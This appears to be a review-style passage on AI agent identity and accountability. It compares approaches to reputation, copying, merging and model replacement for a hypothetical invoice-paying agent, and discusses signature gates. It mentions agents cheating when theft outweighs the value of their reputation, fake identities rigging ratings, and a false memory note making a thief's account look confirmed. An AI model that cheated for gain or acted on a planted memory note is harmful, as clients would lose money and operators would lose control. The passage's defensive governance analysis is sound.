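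Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that an agent can't earn trust through its record. Reputation works for an online seller because the seller stays the same person, usually behaves consistently, suffers from bad ratings and can't easily start again under another name. But an agent's operator can replace its model or instructions under the same name, erase its memory, or copy it at almost no cost. An agent whose weights are fixed also doesn't learn from a penalty unless someone records the penalty in the agent's memory.

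*Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes cheating as profitable when the gain exceeds the value of the lost reputation plus the cost of a new identity. If an agent's good record is worth 5,000 euros in future business and a replacement identity costs 10 euros, stealing 6,000 euros would be profitable. If a few days of small, honest jobs could restore the record, a much smaller theft would be profitable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a system for registering agents on public blockchains. Most registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them, and fake identities were widely used to manipulate ratings on all three blockchains in the study.

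The argument is weaker where the operator is known. The invoice company's clients can rely on its reputation and can sue it. Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works for today's hosted services, but they expect it to fail as agents hire other agents or keep running after their owners abandon them. They would tie identity to the agent's exact configuration and reset its reputation after any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory. They leave open how small a change should trigger a reset. The invoice agent runs 50 times a day and may save a note each time, so if every saved note triggered a reset, it could never build a record longer than a few runs.

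### Copying, merging and replacing an agent

The table applies the four approaches to three cases.

| Case | Qin and colleagues | Ruan | Tallam | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent copied into 100 deployments | All 100 have the same hash | Copying is not an update, so the rule doesn't apply | The copies drift apart as their memories grow | The original's record is weak evidence about the copies |
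| Two agents' memories merged | The receiving agent keeps its hash if its authority doesn't grow | Depends on whether the merger is a major change | Behaviour needs a new comparison | The record starts again |
| Model replaced, mandate unchanged | Needs a signature and a new hash | New identity if the change is major | The same instructions may produce different behaviour | The record starts again |

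Suppose a customer with 100 branches asks the invoice company to copy an experienced agent, including its memory, into each branch. All the copies would have the same hash, so each also needs its own deployment identifier. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026), which judges changes to an agent by whether someone authorised and recorded them, also notes that identical records don't distinguish two running copies.

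Copying can also multiply authority without changing any statement. If the original may pay up to 5,000 euros a day, the 100 copies together may pay 500,000. The company would have to set a limit for the whole group and keep a shared count of what the copies spend. If the original was halfway through a payment, every copy might complete it. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes rules for moving an agent to a new computer so that two hosts can't both act as the sole authority. Those rules don't suit the 100 copies, which are supposed to operate at once, so the company should remove unfinished jobs from the copies before starting them.

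Lawyers face a related problem when they count agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent sets of beliefs and desires. By that measure, the 100 copies might begin as one agent and become several as they learn different things. The number of agents could matter for a theory of legal responsibility, but if an attacker hijacked one copy, the bank would still have to block only that copy's deployment.

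For the second case, suppose one client buys another and wants a single agent with both memories. The two agents have different bank accounts on record for the same supplier. Under the scheme of Qin and colleagues, the first agent's operator signs the exported memory and the second agent checks the import against its own statement. The signature can't show which account is right, so a person has to decide. If the agents had different spending limits, the merged agent would keep the receiving agent's limit unless the operator signed a higher one.

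When two agents are merged, their records can't simply be added together. If one made 2 errors in 10,000 runs and the other made 20 in the same number, the combined rate is 11 in 10,000, which describes neither agent and may not describe the merged one. A company would do better to keep both histories for investigations and start a new test record for the merged agent.

In the third case, the company replaces the model but keeps the agent's purpose, limits and clients. *Governable Individuals* requires the operator's signature for a new model supplier. The companion report's hash covers only the purpose, prohibitions and authority, so it would stay the same. Neither version helps with an unannounced change to a hosted model. Under Ruan's rule, if the company classed the new model as a major change, it would have to transfer or end its contracts with all 4,000 clients, which seems excessive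 when its obligations to them haven't changed.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes measuring how an agent's behaviour changes when its model is replaced. The tester changes only the model and compares the results before and after. The paper separates three kinds of evidence: the agent's own account of itself, another model's opinion, and a comparison with known correct answers. The last is the best evidence for the invoice company, which already has 1,000 test invoices. The company should compare decisions on individual invoices as well as totals, because two models that each get five invoices wrong could disagree on ten.

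The company can therefore keep the agent under its existing contracts while testing it as if it were a new agent. The signed statement shows that the agent still has the authority its clients gave it, and the new test results show whether it should keep that authority.

### Routine signatures and mistaken statements

A signature protects the fleet only if someone reads the request first. If each of the 4,000 agents asked for one new power a month, the company would receive about 200 requests per working day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours a day, and tired staff would probably begin to approve requests unread. Qin and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest a lighter procedure for routine requests within a range that the operator has approved in advance.

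The company could also approve a skill once for the whole fleet. That would leave time for a proper review, but one careless signature would give the new power to 4,000 agents at once. A thief with the operator's key could do the same, and the log would show a valid signature. Requiring a second person to sign for payments and changes to bank details would reduce both risks without slowing minor requests.

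A more basic problem is that the first statement may be wrong. If it is too narrow, the agent needs constant signatures to do useful work, and if it is too broad, the agent never needs one. If the statement from March had said only that the agent may pay suppliers' invoices, the gate would have admitted the wrong payments caused by release 1.4, and the identity hash would have matched throughout.

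A better statement would forbid payments to a new account until a person has confirmed the account. To enforce this, the gate needs a list of confirmed accounts. If the gate took that list from the agent's memory, one false note could make a thief's account look confirmed. The proof in the companion report assumes that nothing the agent learns can alter the gate or the statement, so the company would have to keep the list where the agent can't write to it.

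Writing the rules down at least lets others inspect and correct them, as Qin and colleagues point out. The company could also test its statement before deployment by proposing payments that should fail, such as one to a familiar supplier's new account. If the gate let that payment through, the company would know to correct the statement or the gate before any client lost money.
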